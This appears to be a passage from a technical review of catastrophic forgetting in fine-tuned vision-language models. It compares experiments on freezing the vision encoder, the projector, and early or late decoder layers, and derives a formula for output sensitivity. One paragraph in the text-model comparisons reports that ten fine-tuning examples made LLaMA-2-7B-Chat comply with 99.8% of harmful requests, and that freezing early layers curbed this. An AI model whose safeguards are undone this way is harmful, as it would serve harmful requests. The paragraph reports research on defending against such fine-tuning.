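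| A random half of the weights | 21% to 65% |
| The down matrix (a third of the MLP), OneVision, three orders | 87% |
| The down matrix, Qwen2.5-VL | 58% |
| The down matrix, LLaVA-NeXT | 47% |

The models, tasks and training settings differ, so only large gaps are informative. On OneVision, freezing the down matrix did far better than expected from freezing a random third. On Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT, the benefit was above the range for a random quarter but within the range for a random half. The down matrix probably matters in those models too, but confirming this would require freezing a random third of the same MLPs under the same settings.

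### The vision encoder

Developers have not settled whether to train the vision encoder. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the evidence for multimodal models as mixed, although training the encoder greatly improved the model's results. The model produces vectors for search rather than text, so it has no learned answering behavior that training could damage.

The vision encoder is the first part of the network to process visual input, so it is relevant to the question of early layers. Any change in its output vectors passes through the projector and every layer of the decoder. Zhu and colleagues also trained the encoder on each task separately, starting each time from the original OneVision. Each table cell again gives learning first, then the held-out change.

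| Task | Encoder only | Decoder only |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | +16.1 / −0.8 | +40.0 / 0.0 |
| Counting | +11.6 / −4.7 | +16.3 / −7.7 |
| Medical questions | +3.7 / −2.8 | +26.8 / −0.7 |
| Reading text | +1.0 / −0.7 | +3.5 / −0.7 |
| Clocks | +12.7 / −11.9 | +72.6 / −4.6 |
| Average | +9.0 / −4.2 | +31.8 / −2.8 |

Training the encoder caused more forgetting on average than training the decoder, and less than a third as much learning. The encoder had a sixteenth as many trainable weights and a lower learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁶, against 5 × 10⁻⁶). Counting is the exception, and it also shifts the decoder's answers towards one kind of token more strongly than any other task does.

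Training on clocks lowered the held-out score by 11.9 points when only the encoder was trainable, but by 5.4 when the whole model was, even though the whole model learned six times as much. With the decoder frozen, the encoder may have to distort its image vectors to get the right times out of a decoder that can't read clocks. When everything is trainable, the decoder can do most of the learning and adapt to changes in the image vectors. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

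The encoder's losses look different from an output shift. In the sequence that starts with birds and counting, the decoder-only run fell to 66.4 after counting and recovered to 74.3 during medical training. The encoder-only run fell to 72.7 after counting and then to 70.3 during medical training. By then it had lost 12 points on DocVQA, which tests document reading, and nearly 10 on InfoVQA, which uses infographics, but fewer than 3 on SeedBench. Reading documents and infographics requires fine visual detail, so the encoder may have stopped passing some of it on.

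The model regained most of those points in the next stage, when it trained on reading text in images. That task trains the skill the model had lost, so the model could have relearned it. This recovery is much weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than one during medical training would have been.

The encoder-only run also lost counting ability after training on birds, with accuracy falling from 52.4% to 22.1%. The held-out average fell by less than a point, so checking only the eight benchmarks would have missed this loss. The decoder-only run showed no loss in counting accuracy at that stage. Learning to tell bird species apart may make an encoder worse at keeping separate objects distinct.

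Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference when they added the encoder to full decoder training in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The original held-out score was 61.0:

| Weights trained | After COCO captions | After ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| All, decoder only | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| All, decoder and encoder | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| Selected tenth, decoder only | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Selected tenth, decoder and encoder | 59.3 | 55.5 |

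The first two rows provide little evidence about the encoder because the decoder had already brought the score close to zero. After caption training, the model scored 0.0 on GQA, which again suggests that its replies were in the wrong format. Such replies would hide any change in the visual information the encoder captured.

The last two rows are more informative because those scores had plenty of room to fall. They show that some encoder weights can change at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate Zhu and colleagues used for the encoder, without a visible drop in scores. But Hwang and colleagues chose the tenth of the weights that they estimated would affect the output least, and the decoder could adapt at the same time. Zhu and colleagues trained the whole encoder with the decoder frozen, so the two sets of results are compatible.

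### The projector

The projector also sits early in the model, but training it lowered OneVision's score by only 1.3 points, which suggests that early position alone doesn't cause heavy forgetting. But the projector learned almost nothing, with a gain of 2.3. It has just 20 million weights, and Zhu and colleagues trained them at the same low learning rate as the encoder. In the EMT experiments, though, training only the projector caused heavy forgetting.

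Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *The Projector Forgets Too*, measured how much the projector contributes when it trains alongside the decoder. They put LLaVA-1.5-7B through six tasks, including ImageNet-R, questions about scientific figures, and captioning, and trained the projector together with LoRA matrices in the decoder. After each task they saved both parts. At the end they tested every task with the final model, with one part restored from that task's save, and with both restored:

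| Projector | LoRA matrices | Average score on the six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Final | Final | 60.9 |
| Restored | Final | 69.2 |
| Final | Restored | 74.0 |
| Restored | Restored | 77.7 |

Restoring the projector to its earlier state gained 8.4 points when the LoRA matrices stayed in their final state, but only 3.7 when they were also restored. Restoring the LoRA matrices gained 13.1 points with the final projector and 8.4 with the restored one. The decoder therefore accounts for more of the loss, but the projector's share is also substantial. Part of the damage comes from a mismatch between the two, because each restored part had trained with an earlier version of the other.

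The projector's share of the forgetting varies by task and model. On CLEVR, a set of arithmetic questions about simple rendered objects, restoring the projector helped more than restoring the LoRA matrices. Gao and colleagues also tried keeping one projector per task and blending their outputs according to which task's images a new image most resembled. With the final LoRA matrices in place, this raised the average by 7.9 points on LLaVA but only 2.3 on InternVL-Chat-7B.

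These results concern skills learned earlier in the sequence, not the model's original abilities. Gao and colleagues also trained LLaVA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate Zhu and colleagues used for the projector. The small loss in OneVision may therefore be due more to how little its projector changed than to projectors being safe to train.

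## Early against late decoder layers: the experiments and their conflict

The runs that compared attention with the MLP trained the same matrices in every decoder layer, so they cannot show whether depth matters. Two other sets of experiments do vary depth, but their results seem to conflict over which layers to freeze. Hwang and colleagues started at the output and trained more and more of the decoder. Forgetting was worst once training reached the early layers, which suggests freezing those layers. Zhu and colleagues instead froze the last five layers, trained all the others, and avoided most of the forgetting.

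### Training further back from the output

Earlier tests of methods against forgetting mostly changed only the last decoder layers. ModelTailor's tests covered the last 12 layers of LLaVA, and SPIDER's covered fewer than five. Hwang and colleagues also tested earlier layers because other research had suggested that these matter for understanding images, so people may have good reason to train them.

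They extended training four layers at a time until it covered the whole decoder, 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 28 in NVILA-Lite-2B, and kept the data and settings the same at every depth. They plotted the whole sweep as curves and gave exact scores for full fine-tuning at two depths, the last 20 layers and the whole decoder:

| Model and target task | Held-out: original | Held-out: last 20 layers | Held-out: whole decoder | Target: last 20 layers | Target: whole decoder |
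|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO captions | 61.0 | 57.3 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 101.5 |
| LLaVA, ImageNet-R | 61.0 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 89.7 | 89.8 |
| NVILA, COCO captions | 62.3 | 24.9 | 12.9 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| NVILA, ImageNet-R | 62.3 | 21.7 | 13.8 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

LLaVA fine-tuned on COCO captions is the clearest case. Training the last 20 layers caused 3.7 points of forgetting. Training the first 12 layers as well added 52.8 points, more than nine-tenths of the total, and raised the caption score by only 1.5 points.

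The other three rows are less clear-cut. On ImageNet-R, LLaVA lost 31.8 points with its first 12 layers frozen, and another 19.8 when those layers were trained too. That is about 1.6 points per layer for the last 20 layers and 1.7 for the first 12. Most of NVILA's loss occurred with its first eight layers still frozen: 37.4 of 49.4 points on COCO, and 40.6 of 48.5 on ImageNet-R.

Measuring the loss in points may understate the harm from early layers, because a score that has already fallen to 29 has less room to fall. An alternative is to measure the share of the remaining score that each added layer removes. For LLaVA on ImageNet-R, this averages about 4% per layer over the last 20 layers and 9% over the first 12. For LLaVA on COCO, the averages are 0.3% and 19%. For NVILA, they are about 5% and 8% on COCO, and 5% and 6% on ImageNet-R. Early layers therefore remove a much larger share than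 late layers for LLaVA on COCO, and a moderately larger share for LLaVA on ImageNet-R and NVILA on COCO. For NVILA on ImageNet-R, the shares look similar.

"Early" is also imprecise here. LLaVA lost half its held-out score on ImageNet-R in a run that trained no layer before the 13th of 32. Three methods that merge the original and fine-tuned weights after training performed well when training covered the last 4 to 16 layers, but their performance collapsed when it covered more. The last 16 layers are half of LLaVA's decoder, so the sweep suggests a problem somewhere in roughly the first half, but it doesn't single out the layers next to the input.

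The task matters as much as the depth. With the last 20 layers trained, LLaVA kept a held-out score of 57 after training on either of the captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and 55 after IconQA. Its score fell severely only after ImageNet-R. NVILA lost at least 15 points after each of the four tasks. Its held-out score was 47 after Flickr30k but 25 after COCO, although both runs trained on captions and used the same number of examples. How much a model forgets therefore cannot depend only on the form of the answer.

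It is hard to tell from two models why NVILA is more fragile than LLaVA. NVILA is much smaller, so its last 20 layers are a larger share of its decoder. If the sensitive layers lie about a third of the way in from the input, training the last 20 layers would include them in NVILA but miss most of them in LLaVA. Differences in the models' original training could also explain the result.

### Freezing the last five layers

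Zhu and colleagues measured how much each layer's direct contribution to LLaVA-OneVision's output scores had changed after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 training steps. The last four or five of the 28 layers accounted for the vast majority of the change, and the final two had the largest shares. Early layers' contributions changed comparatively little. The changes grew from each checkpoint to the next in the runs with the most forgetting, which trained the whole decoder or all its MLPs.

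The measurement cannot show which weights caused the shift, but a follow-up intervention by Zhu and colleagues comes closer. They split the decoder into layers 1 to 23 and layers 24 to 28, and trained only one block on the five tasks in their usual order, from birds to clocks.

Training only the first 23 layers taught the model about as much as training the whole decoder, and sometimes more. It also avoided most of the forgetting, including much of the sharp drop after counting. This comparison appears in words and curves, without exact scores. Training the whole decoder in this order had caused a loss of roughly ten points, and freezing the last five layers prevented most of it. That loss was already far smaller than those in Hwang and colleagues' full-depth runs.

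Training only the last five layers caused little forgetting, but the model also learned little, which limited the opportunity for forgetting. This run therefore provides very little evidence about whether late layers are safe to train. The run with the first 23 layers is much more informative because it changed every early layer and the model learned all five tasks, yet most of its general abilities remained. In this model and at these settings, training the early layers was not enough to cause severe forgetting.

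### The combination neither sweep isolates

The two sets of results look less contradictory once they are sorted by which ends of the decoder changed:

| | Late layers frozen | Late layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Early layers frozen** | Original model | Small loss: LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, LLaVA-OneVision (little learning). Large loss: LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-R, NVILA on both tasks |
| **Early layers trained** | Small loss: LLaVA-OneVision. Not part of Hwang and colleagues' sweep | Large loss: LLaVA-1.5 and NVILA. Moderate loss: LLaVA-OneVision |

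Let $F_E$ be the loss from training only the early layers, $F_L$ the loss from training only the late layers, and $F_{EL}$ the loss from training both. The extra loss from their combination is

$$I = F_{EL} - F_E - F_L$$

For LLaVA on COCO, with the first 12 layers as the early block, $F_{EL}$ is 56.5 and $F_L$ is 3.7, so $F_E + I = 52.8$. The sweep doesn't show how much of that sum is $F_E$ and how much is $I$. If $F_E$ were 50, changing the early layers alone would cause severe forgetting, but if it were 3, nearly all the damage would come from changing both ends of the decoder together.

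Zhu and colleagues' results favour the second possibility for LLaVA-OneVision, where fine-tuning each block alone caused little forgetting and fine-tuning the whole decoder caused more. Attention and the MLP interacted in a similar way in the same model. Both studies could then be right, since freezing either the early or the late layers would prevent the harmful interaction. But that would not explain the results for NVILA, or for LLaVA on ImageNet-R, where freezing the early layers still left a large loss.

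### The number of trained weights

The number of trained weights could also explain the sweep, since going from 20 to 32 layers in LLaVA increases it by 60%.

Hwang and colleagues' random-mask runs, which spread the trained weights over the whole decoder, allow a rough check. In LLaVA, a random half of the weights in 32 layers equals 16 layers' worth, less than the last 20 layers contain. In NVILA, a random three-quarters of the weights in 28 layers equals 21 layers' worth, almost the same as the last 20.

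| Model and target task | Held-out: all weights in the last 20 layers | Held-out: random weights across all layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO | 57.3 | 33.1 (half) |
| LLaVA, ImageNet-R | 29.2 | 20.4 (half) |
| NVILA, COCO | 24.9 | 27.1 (three-quarters) |
| NVILA, ImageNet-R | 21.7 | 25.6 (three-quarters) |

Target scores within each row differ by no more than half a point, so the runs learned their tasks about equally well. In LLaVA, the random masks did more damage although they changed fewer weights, which suggests that position matters and that changing the early layers does extra harm. NVILA's scores are about the same in both columns, given that the random runs varied by three or four points, so the number of weights changed could account for most of its sweep results.

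The masks were designed for another purpose, and this check has weaknesses. Changing half of every matrix may do more or less harm than changing whole matrices in half the layers, and equal target scores do not guarantee that the weights moved equally far. Still, the check is better evidence than the sweep alone that early layers play a special role in LLaVA, because it removes the most obvious confound.

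The number of frozen weights also poorly explains why freezing the last five layers of LLaVA-OneVision helps. Those layers hold 18% of the decoder's weights, and freezing them avoided most of the loss. In Hwang and colleagues' models, freezing a random quarter of the weights avoided less than a third of the loss.

### Learning rate and repeated examples

Hwang and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high as Zhu and colleagues did for this decoder, which could make Hwang and colleagues' losses larger. But Hwang and colleagues made only about a third as many updates per task as Zhu and colleagues made in the counting task, and far fewer than the 3,370 in the whole five-task sequence.

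An optimiser like Adam moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. If the learning rate stayed constant and every step went in the same direction, a weight could travel 390 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0078 in one of Hwang and colleagues' runs. In the other set-up, it could travel 0.0057 during the counting task and 0.017 over the five tasks. Real weights travel much less, because steps partly cancel and the learning rate falls during training. But the two set-ups allowed roughly similar amounts of movement, despite the fourfold difference in learning rate.

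The learning rate affects how much a model forgets. When Hwang and colleagues trained the last 20 layers of LLaVA on ImageNet-R, the held-out score was 52.5 at the lower rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 29.2 at the higher rate, with almost the same target score. But they compared learning rates only at that depth. The learning rate could explain the conflict only if it also changed which layers cause the most forgetting. For example, small updates to early layers might cause little forgetting, but updates beyond some size might cause a sudden increase. A depth sweep at the lower rate would test this.

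Hwang and colleagues also trained their models for five epochs, while Zhu and colleagues trained theirs for one. Repeating the data could reinforce a narrow way of answering after the model has already learned the useful part of a task. Neither study varied the number of epochs along with layer depth.

Recovery during later tasks does not explain the result with the first 23 layers either, because the improvement was already visible immediately after the counting task.

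### Frozen late layers as an anchor

Zhu and colleagues suspect that full training lets the model take a shortcut, in which it learns to favour the kind of answer the new task requires but only partly learns the task itself. Freezing the last layers could make that shortcut harder to take. In the harbour example, layers 24 to 28 of the original model can already produce "3" when the question asks for a number and the earlier layers have counted three boats. If layers 24 to 28 are frozen, the other 23 have to produce a state that the frozen layers can turn into the right answer, for example by getting better at counting boats.

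If the late layers are also trained, they can raise the score of number words regardless of what they receive from earlier layers. Frozen late layers would keep the old relation between internal states and words.

The anchor is imperfect because an early layer can still write a vector that favours numbers, and the residual stream can carry it to the output matrix. But that vector also changes what the frozen late layers receive, so the early layer has less direct control over the answer. This explanation fits the result with the first 23 layers and resembles the explanation for why freezing the down matrix helps.

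Experiments with LLaVA on COCO show that changes in the late layers alone don't fully explain forgetting. When Hwang and colleagues trained only the last 20 layers, those layers could have learned the shortcut of turning every answer into a caption. Instead, the model learned to write captions and kept nearly all its other abilities. It collapsed only when the first 12 layers were trained as well.

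Perhaps the early layers can be an anchor too. If they stay fixed, the later layers still receive the old signals about what the user has asked for, and training may be less likely to override them. Keeping either end of the decoder intact might then be enough to protect the model on some tasks. This is speculative, and the large losses on ImageNet-R show that freezing the early layers does not always protect it. A direct test of the late anchor would be to train layers 1 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5 on COCO with the last five frozen. If the held-out score stayed near 57, the anchor would have worked in the model that gave the strongest evidence against training early layers.

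### A collapse in answer format

The dramatic score of 4.5 may not mean that LLaVA lost almost all its knowledge. These are the six scores behind it:

| Benchmark | Original | Last 20 layers trained on COCO | Whole decoder trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 58.3 | 52.7 | 0.1 |
| OKVQA | 58.0 | 48.8 | 0.0 |
| OCR-VQA | 65.1 | 63.0 | 2.5 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
| MMBench (English) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 8.6 |
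| MMBench (Chinese) | 58.2 | 58.0 | 15.5 |

LLaVA's score of 0.0 on GQA suggests that its replies are in the wrong form, as in NVILA's IconQA run. LLaVA probably now responds to every question with a caption, which exact matching rejects even when the caption contains the answer. If so, the sweep's clearest case shows captioning spreading to other tasks. That is still a serious failure for users, and captioning still took over only when the early layers were trainable, but it would be wrong to conclude that the early layers stored the lost knowledge.

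NVILA's results on COCO also suggest a problem with how the model answers. When training extended from the last 20 layers to all 28, OCR-VQA fell from 65.1 to 22.5 and GQA from about 24 to 0.2. The English MMBench score hardly changed, from 25.1 to 25.4, and the Chinese score rose from 15.5 to 29.3. The extra damage appeared only on benchmarks that require a word or phrase as the answer. For LLaVA on ImageNet-R, however, the extra layers lowered every score, including English MMBench from 48.6 to 17.8. That could be a broader loss or a stronger tendency to name whatever is in the picture.

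A change in answering habits could reconcile the depth sweep with Zhu and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurement. Early layers might stop distinguishing a question from a request for a caption, causing late layers to produce the wrong kind of answer. The invented three-layer decoder failed in this way, but freezing its last layer would not have helped. This explanation therefore accounts for where the shift appears, but not for why freezing the last five layers helped LLaVA-OneVision, unless training the late layers was also part of the cause.

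Reading the replies from the runs at 20 and 32 layers would resolve much of this conflict. If neither reworded prompts nor a more lenient scorer raised the scores after full-depth training, the case for a deeper loss would be stronger.

### Comparisons in text models

Researchers have made several cleaner comparisons of layers at different depths in text-only models. The results don't agree on one vulnerable region either.

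Zheng and colleagues provide the best support for protecting early layers. They trained a small model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to 11%. When they froze the seven layers nearest the input and stopped training once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%, accuracy on the old ones was 44%. Mixing a fifth of the old data into the new training kept it at 77%, so freezing prevented only part of the avoidable loss.

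After training on ten examples designed to make it obey any request, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat complied with 99.8% of harmful requests. Freezing its first three layers reduced this to 79.6%, and freezing the first six reduced it to 1.2%. In a knowledge-editing task, however, freezing six layers throughout lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%, while freezing just the first layer, starting after the first of ten tasks, raised it to 70.9%. These runs all froze the earliest layers, so they do not show whether freezing the same number of late layers would have worked better or worse.

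Li and Lee (2024) compared early and late layers in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on a billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text with either its first ten or its last ten layers frozen. Both versions had 22 trainable layers, so the number of trained weights was the same.

| Measure | Original | No layers frozen | First 10 frozen | Last 10 frozen |
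|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.6 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| ARC (science questions) | 53.6 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| Repetition after Chinese prompts | 0.103 | 0.552 | 0.599 | 0.524 |
| Toxicity after Chinese prompts | 0.22 | 5.74 | 7.12 | 4.69 |

Knowledge scores barely changed in any version, so there was little knowledge loss to trace to particular layers. But the model's behaviour changed a lot. It began to repeat itself and produced more toxic text. Freezing the last ten layers preserved slightly more of the old behaviour than freezing the first ten, which is the direction Zhu and colleagues' account would predict. English truthfulness, however, was slightly better with the first ten frozen. Either way, most of the damage remained after training on a billion tokens.

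A more recent experiment also keeps the number of trained weights nearly equal. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, divided text models into five blocks and placed LoRA matrices in selected blocks. They then measured OLMo2-13B's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on two sets of instructions and conversations:

| Layers with LoRA | IFEval perplexity | MT-Bench perplexity |
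|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.53 | 13.58 |
| First fifth | 14.61 | 13.63 |
| Middle blocks | 14.54 | 13.60 |
| Last fifth | 14.65 | 13.72 |
| All layers | 14.70 | 13.76 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that forgetting occurs mainly in the last layers, though their results support this only weakly. Training the last fifth of the layers did slightly more damage than training the first fifth, but even training all layers raised perplexity by little more than 1%. That is far from catastrophic forgetting, and perplexity on instructions is an indirect measure of what a model knows. Training the middle blocks did the least damage, and it also tended to produce larger gains on mathematics problems and a toxicity test than training either end.

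The blocks may also have received updates of different sizes. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-13B, the attention weights in its final layer changed about twice as much as those in its early layers. Larger updates alone could explain why the last fifth did slightly more damage than the first.

*Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) uses the opposite procedure. It takes a language model further trained on new languages and moves groups of layers back towards their original weights. Restoring the middle group recovered the most reading comprehension, up to 7.7 points, while results on translation were mixed. But the middle group had 19 layers, while the first had nine and the last six. Restoring more than half the model should recover more than restoring a quarter of it, so this is weak evidence that middle layers are especially vulnerable.

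### The runs that would decide

The missing experiment would train separate blocks of a multimodal decoder, with equal numbers of weights and equal-sized updates, and test both the new task and the old abilities. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) carries out part of this design by training windows of eight consecutive layers at different depths in LLaVA and OneVision models. Training only the middle layers matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of full training, while training the outer layers gave clearly lower accuracy. However, these results measure how well a model learns to use images, not what it forgets.

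To locate a new skill within a model, *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on pairs of normal and edited pictures, such as a two-legged and a three-legged ostrich. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. Copying only the fine-tuned middle layers into the original model gave 24.3%, and accuracy rose most as the replacement expanded across the final 14 to 20 layers. This suggests that much of the new skill depended on the middle and late layers. If the same were true of other tasks, a developer could leave the early layers unchanged with little loss of accuracy on the new task, whether or not those layers are especially vulnerable. But the test used hybrid models, so the low score for the middle layers does not prove that they lack the skill.

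LLaVA-1.5-7B would be a good model for the full experiment because its results on COCO and ImageNet-R differ so much. Its 32 layers divide into four blocks of eight. Four runs would separate the main explanations:

| Layers trained | If early layers do harm by themselves | If late layers do harm by themselves | If harm requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Large loss | Small loss | Small loss |
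| 25 to 32 | Small loss | Large loss | Small loss |
| 1 to 8 and 25 to 32 | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss |
| 9 to 24 | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss |

The last two runs each train 16 layers, so a difference between them could not come from the number of weights trained. A large loss after training layers 9 to 24 would mean that none of the three explanations accounts for the middle of the decoder. For COCO, a large loss from training layers 25 to 32 is already unlikely, because training the last 20 layers did so little damage. For ImageNet-R, the result of any of the four runs could be surprising.

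Matching the size of the updates would not require new training. If $W_0$ is a block's original weights and $\Delta W$ the change made by fine-tuning, researchers can test

$$W(c) = W_0 + c\,\Delta W$$

for several values of $c$ between 0 and 1. They can choose values that give every block the same relative weight drift, then compare the held-out scores. They would also need to compare blocks at equal target scores. If training layers 1 to 8 did more damage under both comparisons, and the loss survived a change of prompt and a more lenient scorer, the early layers would have a strong claim to being the vulnerable ones in that model.

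## Why a change in an early layer might spread

Early decoder layers might be especially vulnerable for two reasons. Their output feeds every later layer, and they may be where the model connects the image with the question. Hwang and colleagues mention both reasons only briefly. They suggest that extensive updates disrupt the model's internal representations in ways that later merging cannot undo, and they cite two earlier papers to support the importance of early layers in understanding images.

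### The argument from position

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each decoder layer computes from a residual stream that contains everything the earlier layers wrote.
2. The later layers acquired their weights while receiving the early layers' original outputs.
3. When those outputs change, the later layers respond badly to the unfamiliar input and add errors of their own.
4. The same amount of change therefore does more damage in an early layer than in a late one.

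Premise 1 follows from the architecture, and premise 2 from how the model was trained. Fine-tuning usually trains the later layers too, so they can adjust to new early outputs, but only for the kind of input in the new data. If that data is all bird photographs, for example, the later layers are not trained on the altered outputs that the early layers now produce for a street sign.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, since later layers could amplify a disturbance, pass it on unchanged or shrink it. Even if they amplify it, the conclusion still depends on how its effect compares with that of changes in late layers, which reach the output almost directly.

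### From one weight to the output

A theorem by Hwang and colleagues supplies the terms for that comparison. Take a single weight $W_{ij}$ in some layer, which multiplies input activation $h_j$ and adds the result to the value $z_i$:

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} h_j$$

If training changes this weight by $\Delta W_{ij}$, then $z_i$ changes by exactly $\Delta W_{ij} h_j$, and the layer's other values stay the same. Everything after this point in the network is a function that turns $z$ into the output $f$. Let $J_i = \partial f / \partial z_i$ be the rate at which the output responds to $z_i$. For a small change, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

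$$\Delta f \approx J_i \, \Delta z_i = J_i \, \Delta W_{ij} \, h_j$$

and taking lengths on both sides gives the theorem:

$$\|\Delta f\| \approx \|J_i\| \cdot |\Delta W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$$

Changing a weight changes the output by approximately the output sensitivity times the weight change times the input activation. With a sensitivity of 3, a weight change of 0.01 and an activation of 2, the output changes by about 0.06. If the activation is zero for some input, changing the weight doesn't affect the output for that input.

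When many weights change at once, their first-order effects add up. Because the length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, Hwang and colleagues obtain an upper bound:

$$\|\Delta f\| \lesssim \sum_{l,i,j} \|J_i^{(l)}\| \cdot |\Delta W_{ij}^{(l)}| \cdot |h_j^{(l-1)}|$$

The bound can be far too high. Two changes that push the output by 0.06 in opposite directions cancel out, but they contribute 0.12 to the bound. The derivation also covers only one input vector at a time, whereas a decoder applies the same weight at every token position, so the weight's full effect is a sum over positions.

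The formula uses the layer number $l$ only as a label, and nothing in it makes the result larger for early layers, so the theorem does not rank the layers. Ranking them would require measuring the sensitivities, activations and weight changes in each layer. Hwang and colleagues compute sensitivities and activations for their importance score, but they rank weights only within each layer and report no comparison between layers.

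### A chain of identical layers

A toy model shows why position alone is not enough. Let each of three layers add a multiple of its input to the stream, so that

$$y = x(1+w_1)(1+w_2)(1+w_3)$$

With every weight at 0.5, the output is $1.5^3 x = 3.375x$. The theorem gives these effects for raising one weight by 0.1:

| Layer | Input activation | Output sensitivity | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
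| 1 | $x$ | 2.25 | $0.225x$ |
| 2 | $1.5x$ | 1.5 | $0.225x$ |
| 3 | $2.25x$ | 1 | $0.225x$ |

Later layers amplify a change in layer 1, but layer 3 receives a larger input because the stream has already grown, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Raising all three weights from 1.5 to 1.6 changes the output by $(1.6^3 - 1.5^3)x = 0.721x$, which is more than the $0.675x$ obtained by adding the separate effects. The excess comes from products of changes, which a first-order formula leaves out, and it grows quickly with the size of the update. If each weight rises by 0.5, the combined effect is 37% larger than the sum of the separate effects. Damage can therefore compound as training covers more layers, although changes of opposite sign would partly cancel.

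This compounding can mislead anyone who reads a depth sweep. Suppose the chain has 32 layers, and each step of a sweep raises one more layer's weight by 0.1, starting at the output. After 20 layers the output is 3.6 times its original value, and after 32 it is 7.9 times. On average, each of the last 12 layers in the sweep appears to add more than two and a half times as much to the output as each of the first 20, though all the layers are identical. A sweep that started at the input would make the late layers appear to have the larger effect.

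A benchmark can exaggerate the effect of a change in an early layer, because its score stays flat while the right answer ranks first and drops when another answer overtakes it. A shift that builds up through the late layers may therefore show up in the score only when the sweep reaches the early ones.

The random-mask runs roughly test whether compounding damage through identical layers is enough to explain the results. If changing half the weights in a layer moves it half as far, each weight in the chain rises by 0.05, and changing all 32 layers this way multiplies the output by 2.9. The chain therefore predicts less disruption than from fully changing the last 20 layers, but in LLaVA the random half did more damage. For NVILA, the chain predicts similar disruption from changing three-quarters of the weights in 28 layers (3.9 times) and all the weights in the last 20 (3.6 times), and the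 held-out scores were similar. Identical layers with compounding damage are therefore a reasonable first model of NVILA, but explaining LLaVA seems to require an additional effect in its early layers.

### What would make early layers special

Normalisation might be one reason a change in an early layer spreads. In the chain, the two effects cancel because the stream grows and later layers receive larger inputs. A real decoder rescales the stream before each attention step and each MLP, which largely removes that difference in size. If every layer in the chain received an input of the same size and the sensitivities stayed at 2.25, 1.5 and 1, a change in layer 1 would have 2.25 times the effect of the same change in layer 3. But normalisation also changes the sensitivities, so the net effect needs measuring.

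The attention weights in Zhao and colleagues' text model changed more in the final layer than in early ones. The available evidence is therefore against the idea that early weights also matter more because fine-tuning moves them further.

Finally, an output change of a given size might do more harm when it starts in an early layer. This would be the case if the information early layers write, such as what the user has asked for, determined how all the later layers behave. The theorem cannot support this claim about the layers' function, because it measures only how far the output moves, whether towards the right answer or away from it.

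### Where image and text meet

Hwang and colleagues cite two papers for the importance of early layers, both about reducing the computation needed to run models. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) introduced FastV, a method that drops half the image tokens after the decoder's second layer with little loss of accuracy. One explanation is that the first two layers have already copied the important visual information into the question's tokens. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) fuses image and text in a separate module, then feeds the decoder a single image token. This design makes sense if fusion normally happens early.

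Image tokens may be redundant, however. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score rose from 52.7 to 53.7 when about 30% of its image tokens, which hardly differed from one image to the next, were removed before the first decoder layer. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered the score only to 50.1. No decoder layer had processed any of the removed tokens, so early fusion cannot explain why the model still worked without them.

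The most direct evidence for early fusion comes from Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity so that one group of tokens cannot attend to another. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 decoder layers, they blocked attention from the question tokens to the image tokens in a window of nine layers and moved the window through the network. They report the relative change in the right answer's probability, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability before the knockout and $p_2$ is the probability after it.

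The probability fell by about 60% on average when the window was centred on layers 0 to 4, and by less around layer 10. When Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the image separately, the early drop came mostly from blocking patches outside the objects in question, and the later one from blocking patches that showed those objects. They conclude that the question's tokens first receive information about the whole scene and then about the relevant details. In the middle layers, the final position in the sequence receives the combined information from the question's tokens.

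For the harbour photograph, this would mean that the model first adds general information about the harbour to its representation of the word "boats", and later adds information about the three boats. A change in the early layers could then affect the answer to every question about an image.

The results locate the early stage only roughly, because a window centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8. Zhang and colleagues also found less of the whole-scene flow in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in which Hwang and colleagues found the strongest evidence against training early layers.

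### Images can skip the early layers

Other experiments suggest that the early layers do little with images. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* tests LLaVA-7B, OneVision-4B and InternVL2-8B with a bypass that carries the image vectors past a group of layers unchanged and stops text tokens from reading them there. When the bypass covered the first six layers, all three models kept more than 90% of their average performance on six benchmarks without retraining, on a scale where zero is the model's performance with no image. Performance fell to the no-image level only when the bypass covered about half the network.

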